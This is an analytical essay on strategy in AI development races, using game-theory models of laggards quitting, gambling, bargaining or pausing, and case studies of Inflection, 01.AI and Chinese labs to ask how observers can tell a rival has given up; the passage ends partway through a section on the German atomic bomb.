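Suppose the prize is worth 10. In each period a company can take one step at a cost of 1, or sprint, taking two steps at a cost of 3, without seeing what its rival is doing. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. If the leader expected the laggard to quit, it would take one step, and the laggard could tie by sprinting. If the leader expected a sprint, it would sprint too and win. Each company therefore has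 to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the laggard quits 60% of the time and sprints 40% of the time. A laggard two steps behind the leader would always quit.

A company that is one step behind may thus either quit or work harder given the same information. An observer who sees one company quit and another work harder cannot conclude that the one that quit was more pessimistic.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) also studied a race for one prize that the players cannot share. It found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Who wins depends partly on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. The player that is behind is not always the one that gives up.

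### When a 5% chance is worth paying for

Let p be a laggard's chance of winning, V the value of the prize and c the remaining cost of competing. A company should continue if:

p × V > c

A company with a 5% chance of winning a prize of 100 quits if it must still spend 6, because its expected prize is 5. The money it has already spent makes no difference.

A state may also fear what happens if its rival wins. Suppose it would then lose L, perhaps because the rival could coerce it. Winning would both gain the prize and avoid the loss, so the state should continue if:

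p × (V + L) > c

If L is 60, the state continues with a 5% chance of winning, because 5% of 160 is 8. It would quit only if its chance fell below 3.75%. The company quits at any chance below 6%, so it would quit at 5%.

The company's decision to quit also depends on three assumptions common in patent-race models: there is one prize, progress is visible, and second place is worth nothing. If the company could earn 2 by finishing second, continuing would be worth 5 + 1.9 = 6.9, which is more than it costs. The company might also continue if it could not see how far behind it was. For example, if it thought its chance of winning was equally likely to be 15% or 1%, the average would be 8%, which is high enough to justify continuing.

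Research also rarely requires a company to commit all the money at once. Suppose the company can spend 1 on a pilot that has a 10% chance of working. If the pilot works, spending another 5 gives the company an even chance at the prize. The full programme still costs 6 and still wins 5% of the time, but the company can stop after a failed pilot. The pilot is therefore worth 10% × (50 − 5) − 1 = 3.5, so a laggard may reasonably start a programme it will probably abandon.

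In AI, second place is worth something, since companies can sell a model that is not the best. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states doing research toward "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Each smaller discovery on the way also brings benefits. If those benefits are small, a state that falls far enough behind quits. If they are large, it continues for those benefits however far behind it is, even when it has almost no chance of reaching the breakthrough first.

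### Slowing down or gambling

A laggard that stays in the race may still reduce its effort. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) found a similar pattern in a two-stage race. In its simulations, a company that fell behind never raised its spending, although Grossman and Shapiro could not rule out an increase in theory. If the company caught up, both companies spent more. A rival may therefore cut its budget because it is behind, even though it still hopes to win.

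Behaviour in laboratory experiments only partly matches these predictions. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 model and found that leaders did not invest more than laggards unless the laggards were far behind. Even as the gap widened, the leader was far from being the only one still competing. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) did find that players made the most effort when they were tied. Laboratory players are not governments, but their behaviour is a reason to doubt that real competitors quit when a model predicts they will.

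A laggard may also take risks that a leader would avoid. Suppose a laboratory is 10 points behind, and the leader will gain another 10 before the race ends. With a reliable training method, the laggard would also gain 10 points and lose. An untested method has a 10% chance of gaining it 25 points and otherwise gains nothing. The untested method is worse on average (2.5 points instead of 10), but only with it could the laggard win. If the prize is 100 and the remaining cost is 6, the gamble is worth taking.

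*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), named after a desperate long throw in American football, proves more generally that the laggard always chooses the risky method while it stays in the race, however poor the average return. It quits only when the gap passes a certain limit, which is larger if the prize is more valuable or staying in costs less. If the gamble offered no real hope, even a tiny lead would end the race.

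But competitors that are not desperate also make bold bets. If the risky method is somewhat better on average than the safe one, Liu finds that the leader also uses it to push out a laggard that is close to quitting. If the risky method is much better, both sides use it all the time. An observer who sees a laboratory commit most of its chips to an untested idea needs to know how good it thinks the idea is before concluding that the laboratory is desperate.

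### Copying the leader or entering another contest

Copying makes sense if it costs much less than inventing and a copy is worth having. A company that would not pay 6 for a 5% chance of winning might pay 1 to copy a model if the copy were worth 3. The company also needs access to the leader's work, through distillation, theft or published papers.

The chance to imitate a rival can make a company slow down on purpose. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, study two companies entering a growing market, where innovating and imitating have different costs. The companies may race to be first, or each may wait for the other to go first. Waiting is more likely when future demand is uncertain. A laboratory that postpones a large training run could therefore be waiting for another company to pay for the experiments.

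A laggard can also compete for something else. RAND (2026) repeats a description of national competition over AI as a "pentathlon" of five races, including developing AGI, gaining military power from AI and adopting AI throughout the economy. A state that is behind on AGI could concentrate on adoption. This makes sense if the state expects ordinary AI to bring most of the economic benefits, or doubts that the first AGI will be decisive.

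A company might instead release cheap open-weight models. This can make sense if the company earns its money from something the models help to sell, such as cloud computing, or if it wants to reduce the leader's profits. But it might also release them in the hope that outside developers will help it catch up.

### Attacking the leader

A state that cannot win might try to stop its rival from winning. In the earlier example, a state that would lose 10 in a war and 100 if its rival trampled it should attack only if the risk of being trampled exceeds 10%. That calculation assumed that the attack would work. If it works with probability s, and a failed attack leaves the danger unchanged, the state should attack only if:

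s × risk × 100 > 10

At a risk of 30%, the attack needs a better than one-in-three chance of success. The loss from a war with a nuclear power could also be far more than 10, and the attack would then need an even higher chance of success.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a state might accept these odds. It considers a superintelligence that would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that could not keep pace might try to destroy data centres and chip factories before the superintelligence was built. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

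Katzke and Futerman think a race carries a significant risk of such a conflict unless the rival does not understand what superintelligence could do, does not know about the project, or believes it can win. If they are right, a nuclear-armed rival becomes more dangerous when it loses hope of winning. They assume that superintelligence would be decisive without arguing for it, since they aim to show that people who believe this should not want a race.

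Fearon rejects the assumption in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that even AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. Nobody could test such a complicated attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys and keep its command systems off any network. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that even a swarm of AI-controlled drones might leave dozens of warheads working. If so, a nuclear power can survive coming second and has much less reason to start a war.

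Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, though, that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. He also notes that covert sabotage would be hard to trace, and so harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less tempting. The newsletter Import AI summarised RAND's version of this work as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It pointed out that teaching policymakers how much AI could change the world might therefore also make them more willing to attack.

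A preventive military attack still seems unlikely. A government would have to believe that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, that an attack would stop it and that the danger of nuclear war was worth accepting. Doubt about any of these could deter it. Limited sabotage is easier to imagine than a missile strike, because it costs less and the attacker can deny it. The leader can also lower s by making its AI industry harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) includes this in the strategy it proposes for the United States.

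### Selling one's withdrawal

A laggard could also ask for something in return for stopping. Stafford and Trager explain why money works badly. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal.

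Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader compensate the laggard with knowledge instead. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one. This keeps the gap constant until the leader makes the final breakthrough, which it does not have to share. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes its research, the race starts again. The laggard's threat to return to the race remains believable because the gap does not grow.

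Both sides can gain from this arrangement. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives useful technology without paying for the research. In the model, new technologies sometimes cause accidents that harm both states. The deal makes accidents less frequent because only the leader experiments, and it shares designs it has already tested.

The size of the gap matters most when smaller discoveries are so valuable that even a hopeless laggard would otherwise continue its research. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, only one gap leads to a deal:

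| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Does the leader accept? | Does the laggard accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | No | Yes |

If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader than accept a deal. If it is three behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries than share them. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because a leader with more to lose will share with a laggard that is further behind. Frequent or damaging accidents also help, since they give the leader another reason to keep the laggard out of the race. But if the smaller discoveries are too valuable, no deal works at any gap.

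Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Security guarantees from allies also contributed to this restraint, and critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology. The same concern applies to AI, because the shared discoveries would help the laggard if it returned to the race.

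The paper is a preliminary draft and leaves open how states would measure a "unit" of knowledge. It shows that a deal can survive imperfect monitoring. Small-scale cheating may even help by making the laggard more willing to join, while large-scale cheating would probably require visible purchases and hiring. In the model, a lead is a number of discoveries, so we can't tell from a lead of six to nine months whether the United States and China are at a suitable distance. The United States is also restricting China's access to AI technology, which is close to the opposite of the proposed deal.

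A laggard that accepted such a deal would stop its research even if it still hoped to win. It might even have a good chance of winning, which would give the leader a reason to offer the deal.

### Pausing from behind

A laggard might also stop without asking for anything in return. The "pause from behind" argument is that a state sure to lose a race to superintelligence should visibly stop, because the leader could spend more time on safety if it did not feel pursued. The laggard would then lose to a careful winner instead of a reckless one. Once the leader is confident that it will win anyway, it should also pause until the laggard resumes or the danger has fallen as far as it can.

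Suppose the lagging state would lose 60 if its rival won and 100 if the AI escaped human control. If the race continues, there is a 30% chance of an escape and a 70% chance that the rival wins, so the laggard's expected loss is 72. If the laggard pauses and this lets the leader lower the risk of escape to 20%, the laggard's expected loss falls by 4, to 68.

The laggard can compare this with its chance of winning. In the quitting example, a state with a 5% chance gained 8 from that chance but lost 6 by continuing, for a net gain of 2. It could now gain 4 by pausing, so it should stop. But if it thought its rival's victory was as bad as losing control of AI, a safer race would be worth nothing to it, and it would continue.

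The leader also has to cooperate. It must be able to see that the laggard has really stopped, and it must have enough of a lead to win even if the laggard returns. If there are several laggards, all of them have to stop. Trying to create these conditions could be dangerous, because a leader might race harder to make its victory certain.

In May 2026 the person who proposed the argument wrote that they mostly no longer agreed with it. They thought it naively assumed that AI would improve smoothly. If capabilities jump suddenly, a laggard may never be sure that it has lost, or the leader may have no time to pause. They also now thought that a short pause would be nowhere near long enough to make superintelligence safe.

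This second objection is enough to reverse the result in the example. If the pause lowered the risk of escape by only one percentage point, it would be worth 0.4 to the laggard instead of 4. That is less than the 2 it could gain by racing, so the laggard should keep racing.

### Accepting defeat

Acquiescence, or letting the rival win without resisting, makes the most sense when losing would be bearable. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the harm to the state from losing the race might be 10 instead of 60. Its 5% chance of winning would then be worth 5.5, less than the remaining cost of 6, so it would quit. Believing that deterrence will hold can therefore make a state less likely to attack or to keep racing.

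Great powers have occasionally given way without a major war, as Britain did when the United States replaced it as the leading power in the mid-20th century. Weaker states may have no realistic choice but to give way. A losing company has easier options, such as reselling the leader's models or joining forces with it. OpenAI's charter committed the company, in certain circumstances, to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that was close to building AGI.

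Competitors that believe they have lost may therefore respond in different ways, and those that still hope to win may do many of the same things. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has resigned, and that 30% of resigned competitors stop frontier work, compared with 10% of those that still hope to win, perhaps because of an accident or a bargain. If the rival stops, the chance that it has resigned rises to 43%. If it continues, the chance falls only to about 16%, so continued work is weak evidence that the rival still has hope.

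## Can private conduct show that a rival has given up?

A rival can lose hope but keep working in public, so an observer will want to know what it does in private. Private conduct is what an actor does without intending its rivals to see it, such as setting an internal budget or moving engineers between projects. Giving up can itself be private, as when Germany scaled back its work on an atomic bomb in 1942 while the Allies still feared a German bomb.

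### Why trust it, and why not

Private conduct seems trustworthy because it isn't meant for an audience. A laboratory that moves its best engineers to another project presumably wants the work done there, since the move slows the first project. Public statements can be much less reliable. In October 2024 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Beijing start-up 01.AI, said his company would "never abandon pre-training", according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text, and it has usually been the most expensive. Three months later, Lee told the Chinese news outlet LatePost that he had dropped the plan for the company's largest model in May or June 2024, in an interview republished in Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). Someone who saw the company's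 internal plans that summer would have known more about its intentions than the people who heard Lee in October.

An actor that expects to be spied on can also stage its private conduct to mislead the spies. A laboratory that still hopes to win gains if its rival relaxes, so it might write a memo conceding defeat and leave it where an intelligence service will find it. A laboratory that has lost hope may hide this from investors, or from a rival that would offer it less to stop if it knew.

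Leaks cause a different problem, because people choose what to leak. Suppose a laboratory has 50 managers. Each has a 5% chance of writing a gloomy memo if the laboratory still hopes to win, and a 50% chance if it has given up. If a spy copies one manager's memo at random and finds it gloomy, that is evidence of giving up with a likelihood ratio of 10. A newspaper that prints any gloomy memo it can get will find one at 92% of the laboratories that still hope to win and at almost all of those that have given up, so its story has a ratio of less than 1.1, even though the memo could be identical to the one the spy copied.

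A memo or a budget may reflect only one side of an internal argument. A research director can conclude that the race is lost while the owner keeps funding the work, or a finance department can cut a project that the researchers think is about to succeed. An observer who sees only the memo or only the budget may mistake it for the whole organisation's judgement.

### The clues and their other explanations

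The table lists conduct that could suggest resignation, with other reasons a competitor might have for it.

| Clue | Other explanations |
|---|---|
| Cancelling chip orders | A new supplier, rented chips, a secret site, or a lack of money, electricity or permission |
| Spending less | Cheaper training, the end of a building phase, or a goal other than AGI |
| Losing or moving researchers | Better pay elsewhere, a quarrel with managers, or a transfer to secret work |
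| Dropping large-scale pretraining | A shift of computing power to later stages of training, or a partner that does the pretraining |
| Licensing a rival's model | A stopgap while the company's own model is late, or customers who want a choice |
| Gloomy internal memos | A manager trying to rouse the staff or win a bigger budget |

A competitor may also stop because it has discovered that a method doesn't work. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two companies that each pay to find out whether a new technology is worth pursuing. Neither can see the other's results or notice if the other makes a "silent exit". An observer who detected such an exit might learn something about the technology as well as the rival.

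Suppose the observer thinks a new training method has an even chance of working. If the method is a dud, a rival that tests it has a 60% chance of finding out and dropping it. A rival that hasn't found the method to be a dud still has a 10% chance of dropping it for unrelated reasons. A rival is therefore 64% likely to drop the method if it is a dud and 10% likely if it works. On learning that the rival has dropped it, the observer should lower its estimate that the method works from 50% to about 14%. But the rival may have started on a better method and have no intention of giving up the race.

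### When three clues count as one

Suppose the odds that a rival has resigned are 1 to 4, or 20%, as in the earlier chip puzzle. The rival then cancels a chip order, trains a smaller model than last year's and loses several senior researchers. Each of these happens at 40% of resigned rivals and 20% of hopeful ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three clues are independent, the calculation is:

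1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1, and the chance that the rival has resigned is 67%.

But a chip shortage could have caused all three clues. The laboratory can't get the chips it ordered, so it trains a smaller model, and researchers leave for a company with more computing power. Suppose 20 of 100 rivals have resigned, and the shortage has hit eight of them and 16 of the 80 hopeful ones. If the rivals it hit show all three clues and the others show none, 24 rivals show the clues and eight of those have resigned. The chance that a rival showing all three has resigned is 33%, the same as for a single clue. An observer who already knew that the shortage had hit a rival would learn nothing more from the clues.

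Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these two. The general rule is to ask how much each new clue adds once the observer knows about the earlier ones:

combined ratio = r(A) × r(B, given A) × r(C, given A and B)

If the first clue has a ratio of 2 and the other two each multiply it by only 1.2, the combined ratio is 2.88 and the chance of resignation is 42%.

Rivals can make a clue worthless by staging it. Suppose that eight of the 20 resigned rivals cancel a chip order, and so do 16 of the 80 hopeful ones. If a quarter of the other 64 hopeful rivals also cancel an order, just to mislead the observer, 32 hopeful rivals cancel in total. That is 40% of them, the same share as among the resigned, so a cancellation leaves the estimated chance that a rival has given up at 20%. If half of the resigned rivals that would have cancelled also keep their orders to look strong, only four of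 the 36 cancellations come from resigned rivals, and a cancellation should lower the estimate to 11%.

Rivals are less likely to stage a clue when doing so would set back their own work. A false memo takes almost no effort to write, but a laboratory that dismissed its pretraining team to fool a rival would lose months of progress, which is more than most deceptions are worth.

### Inflection looked strong until the end

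Two companies that did leave the frontier offer a test of what outsiders could have known. Inflection AI, an American start-up founded in 2022, trained its own models and offered a chatbot called Pi. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and said it was helping to build the world's largest AI cluster, with more than 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft forms new AI division led by Inflection, DeepMind cofounder*. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said could nearly match OpenAI's GPT-4 on several kinds of task. Less than two weeks later, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that two of Inflection's three founders were leaving for Microsoft. Almost all the staff went with them.

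Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) presented the change as a decision to "lean into" a business that customised models for other companies, and did not mention an end to frontier training. But Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which investigated the deal, concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots.

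Before the announcement, the costly evidence wrongly suggested that Inflection would stay at the frontier. Suppose an observer started at a 20% chance that it was about to leave, then learned of the funding, the chips and the new model, and judged each to be half as likely at a company about to leave as at one that was staying. Treating the three as independent would have cut the estimate to 3%. But the funding probably paid for much of the computing, which made the model possible. Treating them as a single piece of evidence would have left the estimate at 11%.

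The best warning sign, Inflection's weak user numbers, was fairly public. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of British visits to chatbot websites, and the CMA found that Inflection, unlike many competitors, had failed to increase or sustain its user numbers. The CMA relied partly on estimates from SimilarWeb, a web-traffic company, and a rival could have bought similar data. If weak user numbers were twice as likely at a company about to leave as at one that was staying, they would have brought the estimate back to 20%, which would have justified continuing to watch Inflection but hardly predicting its exit.

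It is harder to say whether Inflection had resigned. The CMA could read internal documents from both companies, access that most spies lack. Its published decision blacks out many details but refers to difficulties in keeping up with the leading models. Mustafa Suleyman, the founder who became head of Microsoft's new AI division, told Bloomberg that Inflection had not found an "effective business model". The deal let his team continue its work on consumer AI with Microsoft's money, so Inflection's competitors still faced most of the same people, now with a much bigger budget. Suleyman and his colleagues may have lost faith in winning as a start-up while still expecting to win at a larger company.

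### 01.AI gave up the largest models months before it said so

The case of 01.AI is better documented because Lee explained the decision at length afterwards.

| Date | Inside the company | In public |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | Lee drops Yi-X-Large, a planned model bigger than any the company had built | 01.AI has just released Yi-Large, and Lee talks of creating the Microsoft of the AGI era |
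| October 2024 | Managers have concluded that only large companies can keep building the largest models | 01.AI releases Yi-Lightning, and Lee denies abandoning pretraining |
| December 2024 | The pretraining and infrastructure teams learn that they will move | The company has not yet announced the change |
| January 2025 | Most of those teams join a laboratory run with Alibaba | Rumours spread, and Lee gives interviews about the change |

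The early date comes only from Lee, who had an interest in making the change look planned. If the date is right, outsiders learned of the decision about seven months late. In the meantime, 01.AI released a model that ranked sixth in the world and first in China on a popular blind test, according to TMTPost. A strong release therefore doesn't prove that a company is still aiming for the frontier, because the model may be the last product of an earlier plan or part of a less ambitious one.

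That autumn, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported that two of the country's six leading AI start-ups had cut back their pretraining teams, but it didn't name them. An outsider who trusted the report and knew nothing else would have put the chance that 01.AI was one of them at 33%. Lee's denial should hardly have changed this, because he had reason to deny it either way. KrASIA notes that Baidu, an older and much larger company, denied a similar rumour around the same time. Baidu went on to release new general-purpose models, so nearly identical denials were followed by opposite outcomes.

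The denials were also narrower than they sounded. 01.AI did continue some pretraining, but KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot* quotes Lee as saying that no future model would exceed the scale of Yi-Lightning. *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* (Wu and Lu, 2025) reports that in January he also denied that 01.AI was selling its pretraining team, infrastructure or computing resources to Alibaba. But Alibaba was hiring the staff. TechNode (2025) cites a 36Kr report that 01.AI had laid off its pretraining and infrastructure teams in mid-December and that Alibaba made them offers by the end of the month. Lee called this a reassignment, but a rival would have cared mainly that the staff had left.

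His explanations changed as well. In October he had said money and chips would not be a problem for China's six start-ups if they had enough talent and determination. In January he told one interviewer that Chinese companies faced chip limits and raised far less money than American ones. Among three reasons for the change, he also listed the slowdown of scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve with more data and computing power. That week he told 36Kr, in an interview KrASIA published in translation, that the decision did not come from doubt about scaling laws.

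Alibaba wanted 01.AI's team so that it could train very large models, which suggests that training them still looked worthwhile to a company that could afford it. 01.AI's main problem was therefore probably money, and its rivals would have been unwise to treat its exit as proof that larger models were no longer worth training.

Lee had come close to admitting defeat at the October launch. He said he did not expect to narrow the gap with American developers, because they trained on 100,000 chips and his company on 2,000. He considered staying about six months behind already a good result. He sounded resigned to trailing them but not ready to quit, since he promised at the same event never to stop pretraining. Someone looking for secret documents could have missed these public remarks.

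By early 2025, 01.AI was building its business on DeepSeek's work. The Decoder quotes Lee as calling DeepSeek the company's "primary bet" and saying that only companies with hundreds of millions of users could justify pretraining their own models. In March he predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would be the main Chinese developers left, according to TechNode (2025). Lee was an insider who had just given up the largest models himself, but he was wrong about which of his competitors could keep going. He left out Zhipu and Moonshot, which ChinaTalk counted among the country's leading laboratories in July 2026.

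### Companies that only seemed to be giving up

Meta's spending in 2025 was better evidence of whether it had given up on AI than its setbacks were. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers, and it postponed the largest of them and reorganised its AI division. The delay and the reorganisation both resulted from the disappointing models, so they should not have counted as separate signs of defeat. Meanwhile, Meta was hiring researchers at extraordinary salaries and building more data centres, which would have been of little use to a company about to leave the competition. It released a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

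The absence of a flagship model is also weak evidence that a company has given up. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, then announced Gemini 4 at the end of September. In January 2025, people wondered why Anthropic had not released a 3.5 version of Opus, its largest model. In the interview republished by Wallstreetcn, Lee told LatePost that Anthropic was keeping the model to train its smaller Sonnet, because competitors would use it to train their own models if it were released. Lee was repeating what he had heard, but his account shows how a company could have good reason not to sell a better model it had built. Anthropic has since released several more versions of Opus.

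Licensing another company's technology is just as ambiguous. When Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, it also paid for a licence to use Inflection's technology, at a time when it already had access to OpenAI's models and was expanding its own AI work. 01.AI, by contrast, turned to DeepSeek after most of its pretraining team had left.

A company may even supply its rivals. In the June 2026 discussion published by Brookings, David Edelman mentioned a deal between Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Colossus data centres. A developer that lets a competitor use its computing power may have no ambitious plans left for that power, or it may have spare capacity and want the money. Edelman thought the deal had helped SpaceX's stock-market listing, and xAI has continued to release models.

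A laboratory can be alarmed about its rivals without having given up. In OpenAI's "code red" memo, which leaked in December 2025, Sam Altman, the company's head, told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects. Managers usually declare an emergency because they think more effort could still help. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a laboratory that has fallen behind is resigned to losing, and that 30% of hopeful laboratories in that position would send such a memo, compared with 10% of resigned ones. The memo would then lower the chance of resignation to about 8%. Altman must also have known that a message to so many employees could leak, so it was barely private.

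### Has China given up on overtaking the United States?

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "Below 20 percent" and thought even 20% was very optimistic (Liu, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*). Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) specifies that he meant overtaking them through fundamental breakthroughs. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* adds that American computing infrastructure is 10 to 100 times larger.

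These remarks were public, so they lack the usual advantages of private conduct. The speakers might have wanted Beijing to help them get more chips. Tang's warning is more believable, though, because Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong and the warning could have put off investors.

A 20% chance of winning is also far from resignation. In the earlier example, a company with 6 left to spend and a possible prize of 100 continued if its chance of winning was above 6%. But Lin meant the chance for all Chinese companies together. If five companies shared a 20% chance equally, each would have a 4% chance, and one that cared only about winning would quit. The Chinese government could therefore have good reason to stay in the race even if none of its companies did. The companies would have reason to continue if the government paid them to, or if they could earn enough from coming second.

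In June Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, ChinaTalk reports. Tang could still believe that China was not catching up. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so matching it in December would leave China more than eight months behind, close to the lag that outside testers had measured.

DeepSeek has made similar admissions in writing. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, it said that the gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening, and that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. DeepSeek also said it planned to use more computing power for pretraining in future, which a company that had accepted defeat would have little reason to plan. That plan was easy to announce, but DeepSeek's effort to run its models on Huawei's chips is expensive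 and slow, and it also suggests that the company has not given up.

China's purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip are harder to interpret. Washington has allowed some sales since early 2026, but Chinese companies have imported very few. If a company turned down chips it could easily get, that might suggest it had given up on large training runs, but both governments influence these sales, so low imports are weak evidence of what the companies want. Beijing has a long-term reason to discourage purchases, because they would take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. Import figures also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or obtain through smugglers.

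Refusing H200 chips would be slightly odd for a government that had given up on the frontier and only wanted AI in factories and hospitals, since it might as well buy the best foreign chips available. Refusal makes more sense for a government that expects to compete for many years and doesn't want to depend on an adversary. But a government that cared only about secure supplies might refuse them too. Low H200 imports are therefore almost no evidence that a government has given up, and if anything they are slight evidence against it.

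Staff departures at Alibaba look more serious. In July a ChinaTalk contributor named Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot as China's leading laboratories "now that everyone good at Qwen quit". This was surely an exaggeration, and the researchers may have left over pay or management. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen's open models remained far more popular than Google's, which had 418 million downloads in 2026, or Meta's, which had 227 million. But people can keep downloading models after the team that built them has left. Alibaba could be losing ground, but that would be weak evidence about China as a whole if its researchers moved to other Chinese companies.

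One could read all this as China quietly accepting second place. Its scientists see little chance of overtaking the leaders, it imports few of the chips it is allowed to buy, and its government is mainly interested in applications. Kyle Chan told Brookings that American spending on data centres and computing could reach a trillion dollars next year, and attributed it to the pursuit of AGI. China spends less, which might show that it has stopped trying to keep up.

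The other reading is that China is still trying but doesn't have enough chips. Chan says export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train models on the American scale. The shortage would also explain the low odds Lin gave, the lower spending and the delays to Zhipu's releases reported in late November. Together, these clues should therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence, and they add very little to what an observer already knew, because the export controls are public knowledge.

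The second reading fits the evidence better. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek is paying to change suppliers. Chris McGuire also thinks China still believes it can catch up, according to VOA, but this is an outsider's inference, so the companies' spending on new models and chips deserves more weight. Even so, some Chinese developers may now think as Lee did in October 2024 and be content to stay six months behind. They would keep training and releasing good models, so outsiders would see little difference.

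The state could also take over frontier work in secret. ChinaTalk points out that China's early nuclear and missile programme was highly classified, and that some of its researchers could not talk about their work for decades. If a well-known laboratory stopped publishing and its best researchers disappeared from public view, a secret government project would be at least as plausible an explanation as giving up.

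### What would be convincing

An observer who sees a 20% chance of resignation needs clues with a combined likelihood ratio of 36 to raise it to 90%. Two independent clues with a ratio of 6 each would be enough. A clue that strong has to be something a hopeful competitor would almost never do, usually because it would badly damage the competitor's chances.

Breaking up its pretraining team could show that a company has given up, if it neither replaces the team nor moves it to another frontier project. So could letting go of its chips and electricity contracts without acquiring others. The evidence would be stronger still if the company built its main products on a rival's models and skipped more than one generation of frontier training. Tracking where the people and chips go next would be important, because a secret programme or a merger would need both.

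Even this would mainly show that a company had stopped competing. It might have stopped because of an accident or a bargain, so an observer would also need evidence of why it stopped. The best such evidence is an admission that hurts the company. If a listed developer told its shareholders that it could no longer compete at the frontier, its share price would probably fall, and it could face legal trouble if the statement were false. A developer that still hoped to win would rarely take those risks to mislead a rival.

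By March 2025, 01.AI fitted most of this description. It had lost most of its pretraining staff, limited the size of its models and turned to DeepSeek. Its founder had also said that start-ups could not win a contest to build the largest models. Inflection fitted the description less well because its team continued at Microsoft.

No major competitor in the United States or China clearly showed this pattern in late November 2026. Alibaba came closest, but only because of staff departures, which are not enough to establish the pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all released or announced new models during the year, as did DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, but these models came from decisions made months earlier. If a company lost hope in autumn 2026 and followed 01.AI's timetable, outsiders might not find out until the middle of 2027.

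## How well did rivals read one another in earlier technology races?

Outsiders learned of 01.AI's retreat about seven months late. In the Second World War, the Allies took more than two years to establish that Germany had stopped trying to build an atomic bomb. Many government files from earlier technology races are now open, so historians can compare what a government believed about its rival with what the rival was doing.

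### The German bomb

German scientists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. After war broke out, about a hundred scientists worked in a research effort nicknamed the Uranium Club, in groups scattered from Hamburg to Vienna, according to The New York Review of Books. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, reports that Germany decided in June 1942 against a crash programme to build a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take another three or four years, too late for the war, and Germany needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. The physicists continued with a modest reactor project.

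The Allies had good reasons to think Germany was ahead. HistoryNet notes that the Germans had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. They had also quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of reactor. Many people feared that Germany was up to two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum.

American scientists had almost no intelligence from inside Germany, so they assumed the Germans would act as they would. In June 1942, the month Germany decided against a crash programme, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He seems to have been sincere, but the warning also helped him argue for speeding up his own project.

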